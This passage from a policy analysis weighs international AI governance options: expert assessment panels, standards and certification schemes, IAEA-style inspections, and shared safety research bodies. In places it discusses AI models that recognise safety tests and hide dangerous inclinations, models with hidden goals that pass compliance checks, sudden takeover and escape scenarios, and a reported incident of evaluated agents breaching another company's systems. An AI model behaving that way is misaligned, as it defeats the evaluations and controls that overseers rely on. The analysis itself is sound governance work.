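The other body is the group of experts who write the International AI Safety Report. Governments commissioned the series at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, England. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development each nominated a representative to the advisory panel for the latest edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. More than 100 experts contributed and had full discretion over the content. The edition appeared in February 2026 and has 220 pages and 1,451 references. Two shorter updates, published in October and November 2025, covered developments since the first edition in January 2025.

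The report covers only general-purpose AI. According to the report, models are learning to distinguish safety tests from real use, which makes the tests less reliable. This matters most for one of the report's three conditions for a takeover, that a system is inclined to undermine human control. Testers can measure whether a system can break into a computer, but a system that recognises the test may hide its willingness to do so.

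The two assessments have separate mandates but are not fully independent. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and co-chairs the UN panel, and the panel cites the report for several of its main points. Governments therefore should not treat agreement between the two assessments as independent confirmation.

### The argument for assessment

An assessment cannot stop a dangerous AI system by itself. The argument that it would help prevent a catastrophe has four premises:

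1. Evidence of the danger accumulates before the harm.
2. Experts can agree on what the evidence shows.
3. Governments act on the agreement.
4. Enough time remains for the action to work.

If any premise is false, a good report may still educate the public, but it will not prevent the catastrophe.

### Evidence before the harm

Accidents usually leave the most evidence. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives the example of machine translation in Tigrinya, a language with seven to nine million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Translation systems have mistranslated smallpox as syphilis, and intravenous antibiotics as intravenous insecticides in a sentence telling patients what they had received. Bilingual speakers can spot such errors, and assessors can collect them before a hospital relies on the system. An accident with no small precursors, such as the earlier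 example of several grids failing in one heatwave, would give less warning.

For misuse, the evidence is better on cyberattacks than on biological weapons. Developers of the Firefox browser fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025, after they began using advanced AI models to find bugs. Attackers could use the same ability, so the public can see the danger growing. The panel reported that AI is lowering the expertise people need for biological weapons, but it could not say with confidence how large the risk is. Nobody can run an experiment in which terrorists release a real pathogen, so the first conclusive evidence could be an epidemic.

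Before a sudden takeover, assessors might see warning signs in laboratory tests, but a system that hid its goals would also hide the best evidence. Gradual loss of control would produce years of evidence, scattered across workplaces, courts and elections. The panel found that existing research on AI's social effects captures snapshots but misses cumulative change. Researchers would need to agree on indicators of lost human influence and track them for years. In a conflict among AI actors, much of the evidence would be in military systems that governments keep secret, and the UN panel may not study military AI.

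Critics of an IPCC for AI argue that the research is too thin and that companies hold too much of it. *International AI Institutions* reports that Bak-Coleman and others contrast digital technology with climate change, where scientists have rich data and understand the mechanisms well. They still support a panel on information technology, partly because it could have the leverage to persuade companies to share data. The UN panel's findings support the complaint about company secrecy. Companies largely design their own safety tests, and government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share.

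The conferences and research agendas that Ho and colleagues propose would address the shortage of research but would not provide access to companies' files. The UN resolution gives the panel no right to demand data. At the launch, Ressa said that giving independent evaluators and official statisticians access to AI systems would help close the gaps. Until governments or companies provide that access, the panel can assess mainly what others decide to publish, which may leave out dangerous test results.

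### Agreement among experts

The UN panel is some evidence that experts can agree. Its members come from 37 countries, and most had never worked together before February 2026. Ressa said differences between nations were not the hardest part of the work. But she also described the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because the most contested claims needed the most evidence and negotiation. An unlikely catastrophe may still deserve preparation, so governments also need to know about the worse outcomes that a minority of experts consider plausible. The panel's mandate includes recording disagreements, which can give governments this information if the members describe the minority view in enough detail for a minister to use.

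Experts can agree most easily about accidents and cyberattacks, since other people can often reproduce the failure. They are more divided on takeover, because they must predict the behaviour of systems that do not yet exist. The dispute over gradual loss of control is partly about values. A government that lets AI decide welfare claims may have sensibly delegated a tedious job or given up something citizens should keep, and more data alone cannot settle which. To assess conflict among AI actors, scientists from rival countries would have to agree about weapons their governments do not want them to discuss.

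Roberts objects that the IPCC had a head start that AI lacks. As *International AI Institutions* summarises the point, scientists had carried out almost two decades of multilateral climate assessments before governments set up the IPCC, and there is much less agreement about some AI risks. The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report have already produced assessments without such a history, but this shows only that experts can write a joint report quickly, and they may still have deeper disagreements. A better reply to Roberts is that waiting two decades would be worse if AI keeps improving at close to its present speed. The early assessments would then have to serve as the preparation, and governments would have to treat their conclusions as provisional.

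Politics is another threat to agreement. Governments review IPCC drafts and approve the summaries line by line, so a state can try to weaken conclusions it dislikes. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the bargaining over the new panel. Developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and have more say in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence and largely prevailed. The compromise resolution left the panel's working rules vague, and at the appointment vote Britain asked the members to agree on their procedures and publish them.

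At the launch, Bengio defended separating the science from policy recommendations, arguing that if scientists also recommended policy, governments would fight over the evidence to influence it. Ressa added that a report without recommendations is usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila. The United States voted against the panel, which is a reason to doubt this, although it did so before the panel had written anything.

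Keeping governments at a distance also does not protect the panel from company influence. Oweke counts four members who work mainly for large American technology firms. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reported close ties between the panel and donors who had financed AI companies the panel assessed. The resolution requires members to disclose conflicts of interest, which does not remove them. But excluding everyone with industry experience would deprive the panel of people who know how the most advanced systems work.

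### Action by governments

Governments do not have to act on the panel's findings. At the launch, a reporter asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to test new models before release, and both co-chairs answered that recommendations were not their role. Another reporter compared the panel with the IPCC, saying that decades of explaining climate science had not led governments to do enough. Bengio replied that the Global Dialogue has the political mandate and that scientists can campaign as individuals. His reply does not give anyone a stronger reason to act.

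Governments' willingness to act on a commission's findings varies with the scenario. Most want to prevent terrorist attacks and dangerous accidents, so a clear finding may be enough to prompt new rules. Preventing a takeover could require them to delay systems that could bring large profits and military advantages. The United States' cooperation would matter most, and the Inquirer quotes an American official as saying that the country "will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" open to authoritarian influence.

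Gradual loss of control is even harder to address, because the necessary changes would be costly and no single decision would look dangerous. In a conflict among AI actors, each government would want assurance that its rival was also holding back, and a scientific report cannot provide that.

### Time to act

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page describes timing as a central challenge, because conclusive evidence may arrive too late to be used. The panel calls this the evidence dilemma. The first and last premises conflict here, because waiting for more evidence makes agreement easier but leaves less time to use it.

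The co-chairs answer that governments should act under uncertainty. Bengio advised choosing policies that would work whether AI progress stalls or accelerates, and said that scientists can help by describing the plausible scenarios. This lowers the standard of proof, which governments would have to accept. Bengio noted that economic institutions such as the World Bank traditionally wait for strong evidence, and that studies of AI's effect on jobs take a year or two.

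A commission has the most time in scenarios of gradual loss of control and in accidents that begin with small failures. In misuse scenarios, time may run out when a company publishes a dangerous model's files. In the earlier example of a sudden takeover, no government could shut the system down after 42 days, about as long as the panel took to write its preliminary report. Two automated defence systems could start a war in minutes.

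The grades below are for assessment alone, without standards, inspections or an emergency team.

| Scenario | Evidence before the harm | Experts agree | Governments act | Time remains | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Good for cyberattacks, poor for biological weapons | Partly | Often willing | Until dangerous models spread | Helps under conditions |
| Accident | Usually | Usually | Often willing | Usually | Helps under conditions |
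| Sudden takeover | Warning signs only | Deeply divided | Reluctant | Only before the escape | Helps under conditions |
| Gradual loss of control | Plentiful but scattered | Partly a dispute about values | Unlikely, because change is costly | Years | Does not address |
| Conflict among AI actors | Mostly secret | Hard across rival states | Only if rivals do too | Little once it starts | Does not address |

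Assessment is most useful for a risk that develops slowly, leaves visible evidence and remains in dispute. If everyone already accepts the danger, another report adds little. Gradual loss of control is slow and disputed, but the evidence for it is hard to interpret, and the people who would have to change what they are doing have reasons not to.

### Shorter reports as a remedy

IPCC assessment cycles take six to seven years and IPBES cycles about three, according to Oweke. The UN panel reports every year, and its next report is due for the dialogue in May 2027. Annual reporting may still be too slow. Ressa said in July that the preliminary report's figures ran only through May and already felt old.

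Shorter reports on single subjects can close part of the gap. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI announced its first thematic brief in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) on 21 September. The brief examined an incident only months earlier, in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached another company's systems. A brief can reach ministers while they are still paying attention to the event.

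Oweke notes that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, so errors are more likely to go uncorrected. One serious mistake could give hostile governments a reason to dismiss the panel's other work. The panel could reduce this risk by limiting each brief to what happened and how confident its members are, and leaving broader conclusions to the annual report.

Writing a panel's report faster reduces only the delay caused by drafting. If a company takes four months to disclose an incident and governments take six months to respond, cutting the drafting time from six weeks to two shortens a process of more than eleven months by only four weeks. Early access to company data and an agreement on which findings would trigger which measures would save more time, but the panel has no power to arrange either.

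## Standards, certification and compliance monitoring

The UN panel can describe a danger but cannot make anyone respond. Four other kinds of work turn a finding into rules that developers follow. Setting a standard means specifying what developers or regulators must do, such as testing every new model for its ability to help with chemical weapons. Implementation support means helping countries apply the standard, for instance by training the staff of a new national regulator. Certification means assessing whether a company, product or country meets set criteria and attesting to the result. The assessor is often an independent third party but need not be, according to *AI Certification* (2021). Compliance monitoring means using reports, audits or inspections to check whether developers or states keep to the rules.

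A country can have standards, certification or compliance monitoring without having the other two. It might copy an excellent standard into its laws but employ no engineers who can apply it. A company might earn a certificate in January and remove a safeguard in March, and nobody would notice without checking again.

### The Advanced AI Governance Organization

Ho and colleagues assign all four kinds of work to one proposed body, the Advanced AI Governance Organization. Governments could run it alone or share control with companies and civil society groups. It would have two objectives, weighted according to the dangers it had to deal with.

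One objective is to spread and harmonise AI regulation. International standards would save national regulators from having to work out which rules they need, put pressure on governments to adopt safety measures, and make later agreements easier to negotiate. Helping countries implement the standards could also matter commercially, because future rules may keep powerful AI out of countries that regulate it badly.

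The other objective is to monitor compliance, which becomes necessary when states have reasons to undercut one another. For example, one country might require three months of safety tests before a company may release a model, while its neighbour requires two weeks. If companies threatened to move, the first country might cut its tests to a month. If both countries had accepted a common minimum and an outside body checked them, neither could quietly cut its tests to attract business.

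Ho and colleagues expected that international standard-setting would be slow, that states would be hard to persuade to join, and that it would be difficult to decide which systems to regulate. Billions of people already use AI, so the organisation would have to concentrate on the most advanced systems. But a model that was at the frontier a year ago may now be outdated and widely available. They concluded that the organisation may be valuable if AI poses global risks of misuse and accident that countries' own technical defences cannot handle.

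### From self-reports to inspections

Ho and colleagues describe a range of monitoring, from light to intrusive, with existing agreements and bodies as examples.

| Method | Example | Who checks what | What may follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Paris Agreement on climate change | Each government reports on its own measures | Criticism from other governments |
| Audit of countries | ICAO; Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering | International assessors check a country's laws and regulators | Other countries ban its airlines; banks avoid it |
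| Inspection of sites | IAEA | International inspectors visit nuclear sites | Referral to the UN Security Council |

Self-reporting costs little and reveals few secrets, but a government that wants to cheat can leave things out. In AI, self-reporting could mean that developers register their large training runs. An audit can expose a weak regulator, although it may miss a single company's violation. ICAO audits governments and leaves them to oversee airlines. It publishes its safety findings but shares its security findings only with member states, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

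Inspectors can catch violations on site, but this is the hardest kind of monitoring to agree on because governments fear exposing state secrets. Ho and colleagues suggest that automated checks could examine large training runs without revealing how a company trains its models. Such runs are also easier to track than most software projects because they need so much computing power.

An institution that finds a violation may be unable to stop it. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) points out that the IAEA cannot punish anyone and depends on the major powers for enforcement. After whistleblowers revealed Iran's secret nuclear programme, IAEA inspectors found violations, and sanctions led to a deal that took effect in 2016. The United States withdrew two years later, which greatly weakened the deal. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons suspended Syria's privileges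 in 2021, but stronger measures failed in the Security Council, where Russia supported Syria. If an AI body relied on the Security Council for enforcement, the United States and China, the two countries with the most computing power for AI, could veto action against violators.

### Certifying countries

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed a five-step scheme that enforces standards through trade. The last step is optional.

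1. Countries with advanced AI industries set up national regulators and help other countries do the same.
2. A group of states founds an International AI Organization, which writes minimum standards together with national regulators and companies.
3. The organisation assesses each country. To earn a certificate, a country must have put the standards into law and be able to enforce them.
4. Certified countries ban imports of goods if any AI in the supply chain comes from an uncertified country. They may also refuse to sell chips and other AI inputs to uncertified countries.
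5. After a transition period, a country must have these trade rules in its own law to keep its certificate.

For example, a carmaker might use a navigation system from a software firm in an uncertified country. Certified countries would refuse to import the cars, so the carmaker would look for another supplier. The software firm would then have a reason to press its own government to meet the standards.

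Under many international agreements, each government hopes that another will punish violators, because doing so is expensive and strains relations. The fifth step makes punishment the default, so a government that wants to spare a violator has to get the rules changed. However, fewer states may then be willing to sign at the start. If a large market later left, others might follow, and the scheme could shrink to its weaker version or collapse.

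Trager and colleagues also sketched what the standards might require. National regulators would license models trained with more than about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, companies that use large amounts of computing power for training, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A company would have to describe a model's data, hardware and training before creating it, and a data centre could not rent chips to an unlicensed company. Regulators could therefore block a dangerous model before it was created.

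The organisation would certify countries instead of companies partly to protect secrets. National regulators would examine companies at home, so international staff would see much less. Smaller countries that could not afford a regulator could ask the organisation to monitor their companies. The weakness of this arrangement is its reliance on national regulators, one of which might protect its country's leading company.

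Secrecy would also make the standards harder to write. If engineers in one country found a way to train models with a tenth of the computing power, the licensing threshold would be ten times too high, but their government might not want to tell foreign officials why. It could recommend a lower threshold without explaining it, much as governments share intelligence with the IAEA without naming their sources. Other countries might then be less willing to adopt the change.

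Trager and colleagues cite aviation and finance as evidence that such schemes work. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when governments agreed to create ICAO, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers rose many thousandfold. Engines, radar and pilot training also improved, so the figures do not show how much ICAO contributed. The share of countries complying with the FATF's 40 recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022. These figures are better evidence that outside pressure changes laws, but Trager and colleagues concede that it is hard to measure whether money laundering has declined.

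### International standards and checks in 2026

In 2023, Ho and colleagues found some early AI standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), but little implementation support, oversight or certification. That December the two organisations published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage their AI systems. Independent auditors can certify a company against it, but the certificate covers the company's management practices and does not show that a particular model is safe.

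Governments and companies have since issued several joint declarations. Nichols (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, reports that Canada, other governments and developers including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere joined one in Paris in November 2026. In this diplomatic statement, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories accept that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. LaCasse (2026), in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, reports that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to the ten Dumfries House Principles in December. A promise of responsible development can serve as a standard only if outsiders can test whether a company has kept it.

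Two proposals from September 2026 would go further. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. A few days later, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the three companies were planning an authority modelled on FINRA, through which American securities firms regulate their own industry under government supervision.

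A company-run authority would have the necessary expertise and could start quickly, but its members would be judging themselves. Trager and colleagues describe industry capture of standards bodies as a constant concern. They point to the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber and gives environmental, social and economic members equal voting power.

National AI institutes test some models together, and the UN's advisory body proposed an exchange for AI standards, but neither arrangement gives an international body the power to refuse a developer a licence. Existing rules largely exclude military systems. The EU's AI Act exempts systems made exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found similar exemptions in many of the other jurisdictions it covered.

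### The scenario behind standards and monitoring

Each part of a system of standards, certification and compliance monitoring depends on a condition. Regulators can license only the developers they know about. Experts can write a standard only if somebody knows how to do the work safely. Checking compliance prevents harm only if the harm comes from breaking the rules. An international body is most useful if states would otherwise undercut one another.

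In the scenario these conditions describe, a well-known company falls behind a foreign rival and skips a test that experts consider essential. Its government ignores this because it wants the company to win. The model then fails in thousands of hospitals, or a criminal group uses it to attack a bank. With common standards and outside checks, the company would have run the test and fixed the fault.

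Standards, certification and monitoring fit accidents best, as Ho and colleagues' full list does, and together they cover most accidents whose causes people understand. They help against misuse as long as dangerous models stay with licensed companies, so the grade for misuse is "helps under conditions". They also reduce race pressure, because if every certified country requires the same tests, a company gains nothing by moving to another, and each government has some evidence that its rivals are not neglecting safety.

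Gradual loss of control does not fit this function, because it can happen without anyone breaking a rule. For conflict among AI actors, the grade depends on the form of monitoring. Inspections would help if rival powers accepted them for their military systems. Trager and colleagues' certificates would not address such conflict, because they cover only civilian AI. Trager and colleagues chose this limit because private companies lead the field and arms control is slow, and they hoped that civilian rules would later influence military ones.

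### A developer that follows every rule

Suppose a licensed company registers its training run, protects its data centre, carries out every required test and reports the results honestly, but its model has learned to pursue a goal of its own and to behave well whenever it recognises a test. Inspectors would find no violation because the company has committed none. The UN panel concluded that existing oversight could not reliably catch such a model, so more frequent inspections of the same kind would not help. A certificate could do harm if it led customers and officials to trust the model more than the tests justified.

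A stricter standard could require a company to prove that its model is aligned before using it. Nobody yet has a reliable way to prove this for highly autonomous systems, so the standard would amount to a ban on using them, similar to the limits on training and chips that some authors propose to prevent superintelligence.

Other standards could reduce the danger without settling whether the model is aligned. They might require the company to isolate the model from the internet, record everything it does, have a person approve risky actions and rehearse shutting it down. These measures help only if the staff follow them, the model cannot get around them and they apply early enough. A company may use a new model for its own research months before selling it, so rules that begin at release could come too late. The most important condition for standards to help against a sudden takeover is that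 they govern how companies handle models they do not fully understand.

### A model anyone can download

Certification and monitoring do not address misuse of a dangerous model whose weights, the numbers that training produces, are already public. Users can remove the safeguards and run the model in any country. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that running it takes far less computing power than training it. A regulator then has no licensed operator to inspect and may not find a data centre large enough to need a licence.

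Before a model is published, a standard could require tests for dangerous abilities and forbid the company to publish the weights if the model fails. But a developer in an uncertified country might publish a model that would fail, and it would have no sales of the model to lose because it gives the model away. Its government could still come under pressure, because the trade ban would also cover goods made with that AI. None of this would stop a terrorist who had already downloaded the weights.

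Theft could have the same result as publication. Trager and colleagues sketch licences that would require data centres to defend models against attackers, although they expect that determined states could steal them anyway. They also see a reason for hope, because the five permanent members of the Security Council share an interest in keeping small groups from threatening them, for instance with openly published models. Governments that could not agree to inspect one another's companies might still agree on a test that every model must pass before publication.

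### How long the IAEA took

Critics object that international bodies move too slowly for AI, and the IAEA's history provides evidence for this. Most of the dates below come from Aparo's *IAEA safeguards* (2022) and the IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards*.

| Year | Step | Years since founding |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | States found the agency | 0 |
| 1961 | Its board approves the first safeguards document | 4 |
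| 1968 | The Non-Proliferation Treaty opens for signature and makes the agency's inspections central to it | 11 |
| 1972 | The first safeguards agreement under the treaty takes effect, in Finland | 15 |
| 1997 | The Additional Protocol gives inspectors wider access to information and places | 40 |

RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency was founded more than a decade after the end of the Second World War. States were also slow to accept its latest powers, set out in the 1997 Additional Protocol. In 2024, 45 of the 182 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements still did not have the protocol in force, according to figures in Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

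On the same timetable, an AI agency founded in 2027 would have its first safeguards document in 2031 and its stronger powers in 2067. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model of a given ability falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that cost 100 million dollars to train in 2027 would cost about 1 million in 2031. Many more people could then build one, and the agency would have to find them all.

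The early rules were also weak. According to the historian and former IAEA official David Fischer (IAEA Bulletin, 1997), the 1961 system covered only research reactors up to a certain size. A government had to consent to each inspector, received at least a week's notice of a routine visit and chose the inspector's route into and out of the country. With a week's notice, an AI company could move a forbidden model to another country and delete the records.

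But much of the delay came from politics and could be shorter for AI. Newly independent countries distrusted foreign inspectors, and the Soviet Union opposed the 1961 system until 1963, when it dropped its opposition. The agency extended its safeguards to large reactors the following year and began adopting a much broader system in 1965. It gained its 1997 powers only a few years after learning of Iraq's secret programme. The agency could change fairly quickly when the major powers wanted stronger rules or after an embarrassing scandal.

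Other bodies started faster. Fifty-two governments took about a month to negotiate the convention that created ICAO, and they signed it in December 1944. The large industrial democracies set up the FATF quickly once France and the United States supported it. RSIS (2023), a school of international studies in Singapore, likewise argues that AI regulation need not take decades. Trager and colleagues suggested that governments could agree on the structure of the organisation they proposed within six months of a summit and write the detailed standards separately. The dates suggest that governments can create an AI body in time if the leading powers want one, but they give less reason to expect that its first inspection rules would be adequate.

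Fischer's history also helps explain why the agency concentrated on declared sites for so long. The system it adopted in 1971 encouraged careful accounting at those sites, and inspectors looked for small amounts of missing plutonium. Officials had speculated in the 1960s about secret plants but considered them a matter for intelligence services. Satellites later revealed two undeclared sites in North Korea. An AI body that counted every chip in registered data centres could likewise overlook unregistered ones, and it would need intelligence from member states to find them.

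### Smaller and faster clubs

According to *International AI Institutions*, clubs of like-minded countries such as the G7 can often move faster because their members already agree on a good deal. Trager and colleagues add that such countries share sensitive information more readily and trust one another's judgement when they cannot share it. A club could therefore agree on a test for dangerous models sooner than a universal body could.

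The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is the most encouraging precedent. The G7 founded it in 1989, and the International Monetary Fund and the Security Council later accepted its standards. Many countries that are not full members follow the standards because they consider it in their own interest. Others follow them because banks tend to avoid countries on the FATF's blacklist. An AI club that included most of the large markets could exert similar pressure through trade.

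A club would have less legitimacy, because countries outside it would have to obey rules they had no part in writing, and poorer countries might suspect that the rules protected richer countries' companies. Ho and colleagues warn that a club may find it harder to enlist other countries later. The Carnegie Endowment warned in 2024 that rival coalitions might copy the method. In July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia and Brazil, signed an agreement to establish the China-backed World AI Cooperation Organisation, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). If two blocs each certified their own members, a government could choose the one with the easier standards, and the blocs would undercut each other's standards as individual countries do now.

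Trager and colleagues propose pursuing the two approaches in parallel. All countries would negotiate a global minimum, while a smaller group would start immediately with stricter rules and admit others over time. Countries without leading AI companies would also get seats on the board. The IAEA reserves board seats for the ten countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and a similar rule could give the leading AI countries a reason to stay. But each added member can slow decisions, so a club trying to act quickly would probably set its first standards before expanding. Newcomers would then have little influence over the rules that matter most to them.

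## Joint safety research and shared access to advanced AI

Regulators can only require safety methods that already exist, and nobody yet has a reliable method for keeping highly autonomous AI systems under human control. One response is joint safety research, in which several countries or companies pool money, scientists and equipment to look for such methods. A different function is for an international body to develop frontier AI, or buy access to it, and decide who may use it.

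People use the phrase "CERN for AI" for both joint safety research and shared access to advanced AI. The two functions need similar resources, chiefly scientists and large data centres, but a laboratory could study why models hide their goals without training a frontier model, and a body that distributes access to powerful AI need not do any safety research. A few proposals would have governments ban all AGI projects except a single global one, so they are mainly proposals for a prohibition.

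Ho and colleagues proposed an AI Safety Project for safety research and a Frontier AI Collaborative to develop and distribute advanced systems. They expected some overlap, since the Collaborative would probably do safety research too and, with more money, could become a leading Safety Project.

### The AI Safety Project

The Safety Project is modeled on CERN and ITER, the experimental fusion reactor that a group of countries is building in France. It would have a great deal of computing power, a staff of engineers, and access to advanced models under agreements with leading developers. It would recruit leading experts to make advanced systems more reliable and harder to misuse. These experts might design tests for dangerous abilities, training methods that reduce them, or ways to secure and monitor systems in use. CERN and ITER belong to governments, but Ho and colleagues wanted companies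 and civil society groups to take part in the Project because those organizations employ many of the people with the relevant skills.

The economic argument is that safety research is a public good. If a company spends 50 million dollars on a method that stops models from helping poisoners, everyone who might have been poisoned benefits, including people who never buy the company's products. The company recovers only part of that value, so it has reason to spend too little. A shared project spreads the cost. Ho and colleagues also hoped that the project's reputation would attract scientists who would not otherwise work on safety, and that researchers would learn of one another's results sooner.

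Because perceptions of AI risk vary around the world, Ho and colleagues expected the Project to start with a small group, such as the American and British governments, leading AI companies and civil society groups. Membership would have to broaden later for developers everywhere to recognise the research. The Project would publish its safety findings and could license other inventions cheaply to member states, which would give governments a commercial reason to join.

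### When pooled research would prevent a catastrophe

The Project would be decisive if the danger comes from a solvable technical problem and a shortage of money and people is delaying the solution. Making systems reliable in unfamiliar conditions seems to fit this description fairly well. Money is less clearly the main obstacle to detecting hidden goals. More researchers can run more experiments at once, but they save little time if each experiment depends on the result of the last. Without a promising idea, a large budget may mostly pay for bigger trials of methods that do not work. The best reply is that a large programme can afford to try many unlikely ideas, which matters most when nobody knows which will succeed.

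The results would also have to arrive in time:

time to set up the project + time to find a method + time for developers to adopt it < time until someone builds a system that needs it

For example, governments might take two years to negotiate and equip the Project, its scientists might take three more to find a test that exposes hidden goals, and developers might take another year to adopt it. If a company trains a system with dangerous hidden goals in the fourth year, the test comes two years too late. Paying existing laboratories to begin at once would shorten the first stage. But no amount of funding can guarantee that the research succeeds in time, and nobody knows when a company might train such a system.

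Finally, developers would have to use the results. They will gladly adopt a method that makes a model more dependable for paying customers, but a company may refuse one that adds a fifth to the cost of running the model, or delays its release by three months, if its rivals do not accept it too. The Project would then need a standards body to make the method compulsory and regulators to check that companies use it.

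### Diverted researchers and restricted models

One objection is that the Project would draw safety researchers away from frontier AI companies. Researchers who work beside the developers understand the systems better, and a company that loses them may have nobody left to object to a risky release. Ho and colleagues suggest dual appointments or advisory roles, so that researchers could join the Project without leaving their companies. They add that the problem may shrink if safety work becomes an established practice separate from research and development.

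Developers may also refuse to share their models. A visiting researcher could copy a model's weights, train an imitation on its answers, or learn enough about its design to reproduce it. The developer would lose a valuable secret, and a dangerous technology might spread. The Project could restrict its membership, divide sensitive information among teams, limit what each researcher can do with a model, and review work internally, as long as other scientists could still check the results.

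How much access researchers need depends on their work. Those who design tests for dangerous abilities or try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour can often use an interface that does not reveal the model's weights. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, requires the weights, but Ho and colleagues think that older and less sensitive models may be good enough. This argument is weaker in the scenario of a sudden AI takeover. If a new model has hidden goals that its predecessor lacked, researchers can find them only in the new model, the one its owner guards most closely.

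Key AI companies have since committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, according to Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 people, welcomes the companies' calls for such arrangements and sets conditions for them. Under the letter's terms, frontier companies should not own or govern the evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on their findings. The evaluators should have full control over what they write, and each company should admit several evaluation organisations with different expertise.

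Embedded evaluators would avoid much of the problem of getting access to models by studying the newest systems on company premises. But their job is to judge risks, and a company that learns its model is dangerous may still not know how to fix it. The case for a Safety Project therefore depends increasingly on its ability to develop fixes.

### The Frontier AI Collaborative

The Collaborative would be a partnership between governments and companies. Since advanced systems are expensive to develop, it could buy access from existing developers or pay them for suitable products. Gavi, the vaccine alliance, similarly negotiates bulk contracts with drug companies for low-income countries. Ho and colleagues also mention bodies that would hold a dangerous technology themselves, such as the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank and the Atomic Development Authority that governments discussed after the Second World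 War.

The Collaborative is partly meant to serve people whom companies neglect. Commercial systems may work badly in their languages, cost too much, or come with restrictions that prevent local developers from adapting them. Ho and colleagues doubt that access alone would help much, because people also need training, infrastructure and local businesses that can use the technology. They are unsure whether the Collaborative would be an effective form of development aid. The UN's advisory body later proposed a capacity network and a fund with similar aims.

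This part of the plan assumes the harm is exclusion from AI, which is not one of the five catastrophes. Ho and colleagues' more speculative arguments are about safety, and each depends on a different course of events.

The Collaborative could encourage countries to join an agreement by offering its technology to those that accept stricter regulation or limits on military AI. The offer works if a country wants the technology and cannot easily get it elsewhere. The United States and China, whose consent matters most, already have advanced AI. Other countries can download capable models without accepting inspections. Veronika Blablová, one of the experts in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), writes that cheap Chinese models with permissive licences are spreading internationally. The Collaborative would need to offer something better than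 a download, such as a more capable system or the computing power to run it.

A neutral Collaborative could ease a race between countries. If a country could rely on the Collaborative's systems, falling behind a rival would be less dangerous, and its government might let companies finish three months of safety tests instead of cutting them to two weeks. For this to work, the Collaborative must stay close to the frontier, and the rivals must believe that it is neutral. Staying close to the frontier is expensive, which Ho and colleagues illustrate with a 2023 press report on Anthropic's four-year, 5-billion-dollar plan. It also exposes the Collaborative to race pressure, because its managers would have a reason to skip tests whenever a competitor moved ahead. A leading power might see the Collaborative as another rival.

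**Protection against other people's AI.** The Collaborative could use its systems to repair security flaws in critical infrastructure, counter disinformation campaigns, spot misuse or failures of deployed AI, and monitor compliance with rules. Its experts would also have a head start in studying threats that other systems might soon pose. Ho and colleagues think this would be especially useful if training becomes so cheap that many people can build dangerous models. Licences and inspections would then miss too many developers, and the remaining option would be to defend against their attacks.

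Protection of this kind requires defenders to keep up with attackers. They may be able to do so in cybersecurity, where Firefox developers used AI to find flaws and could repair them before anyone exploited them. But a hospital that never installs the repairs stays vulnerable. Biological attacks are harder to defend against. An AI system might help design a vaccine, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and vaccinate millions while the disease spread.

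### The danger of sharing protective AI

An AI system that can find weaknesses in a power grid to repair them can also find them for an attacker. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the systems best able to protect the world may pose an exceptional risk of misuse. Wide access increases this risk, because users can imitate a model by training another one on its answers, and each additional data centre that runs the model is another place where someone could steal its weights.

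*International Institutions for Advanced AI* proposes that its Frontier AI Collaborative have a clear mandate, a shared understanding among members of what the models could do, and strict limits on the movement of model weights. The Collaborative might also have to exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes, or require members to join a governance regime first. An excluded state would have little reason to consider the coalition neutral, so protecting against misuse could undermine the attempt to ease an AI race. Underserved countries currently lack the freedom to adapt models, and keeping the weights secret would limit how much of it the Collaborative could give them.

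The Collaborative could avoid some of this conflict by running two programmes, one to distribute modest systems widely and another to reserve the most powerful ones for a small defensive team. This might disappoint countries that joined in the hope of controlling frontier AI, and they would have to trust the team.

### Both bodies in the five scenarios

The grades below treat each body separately and assume that it has the staff, money and model access it needs.

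| Scenario | AI Safety Project | Frontier AI Collaborative |
|---|---|---|
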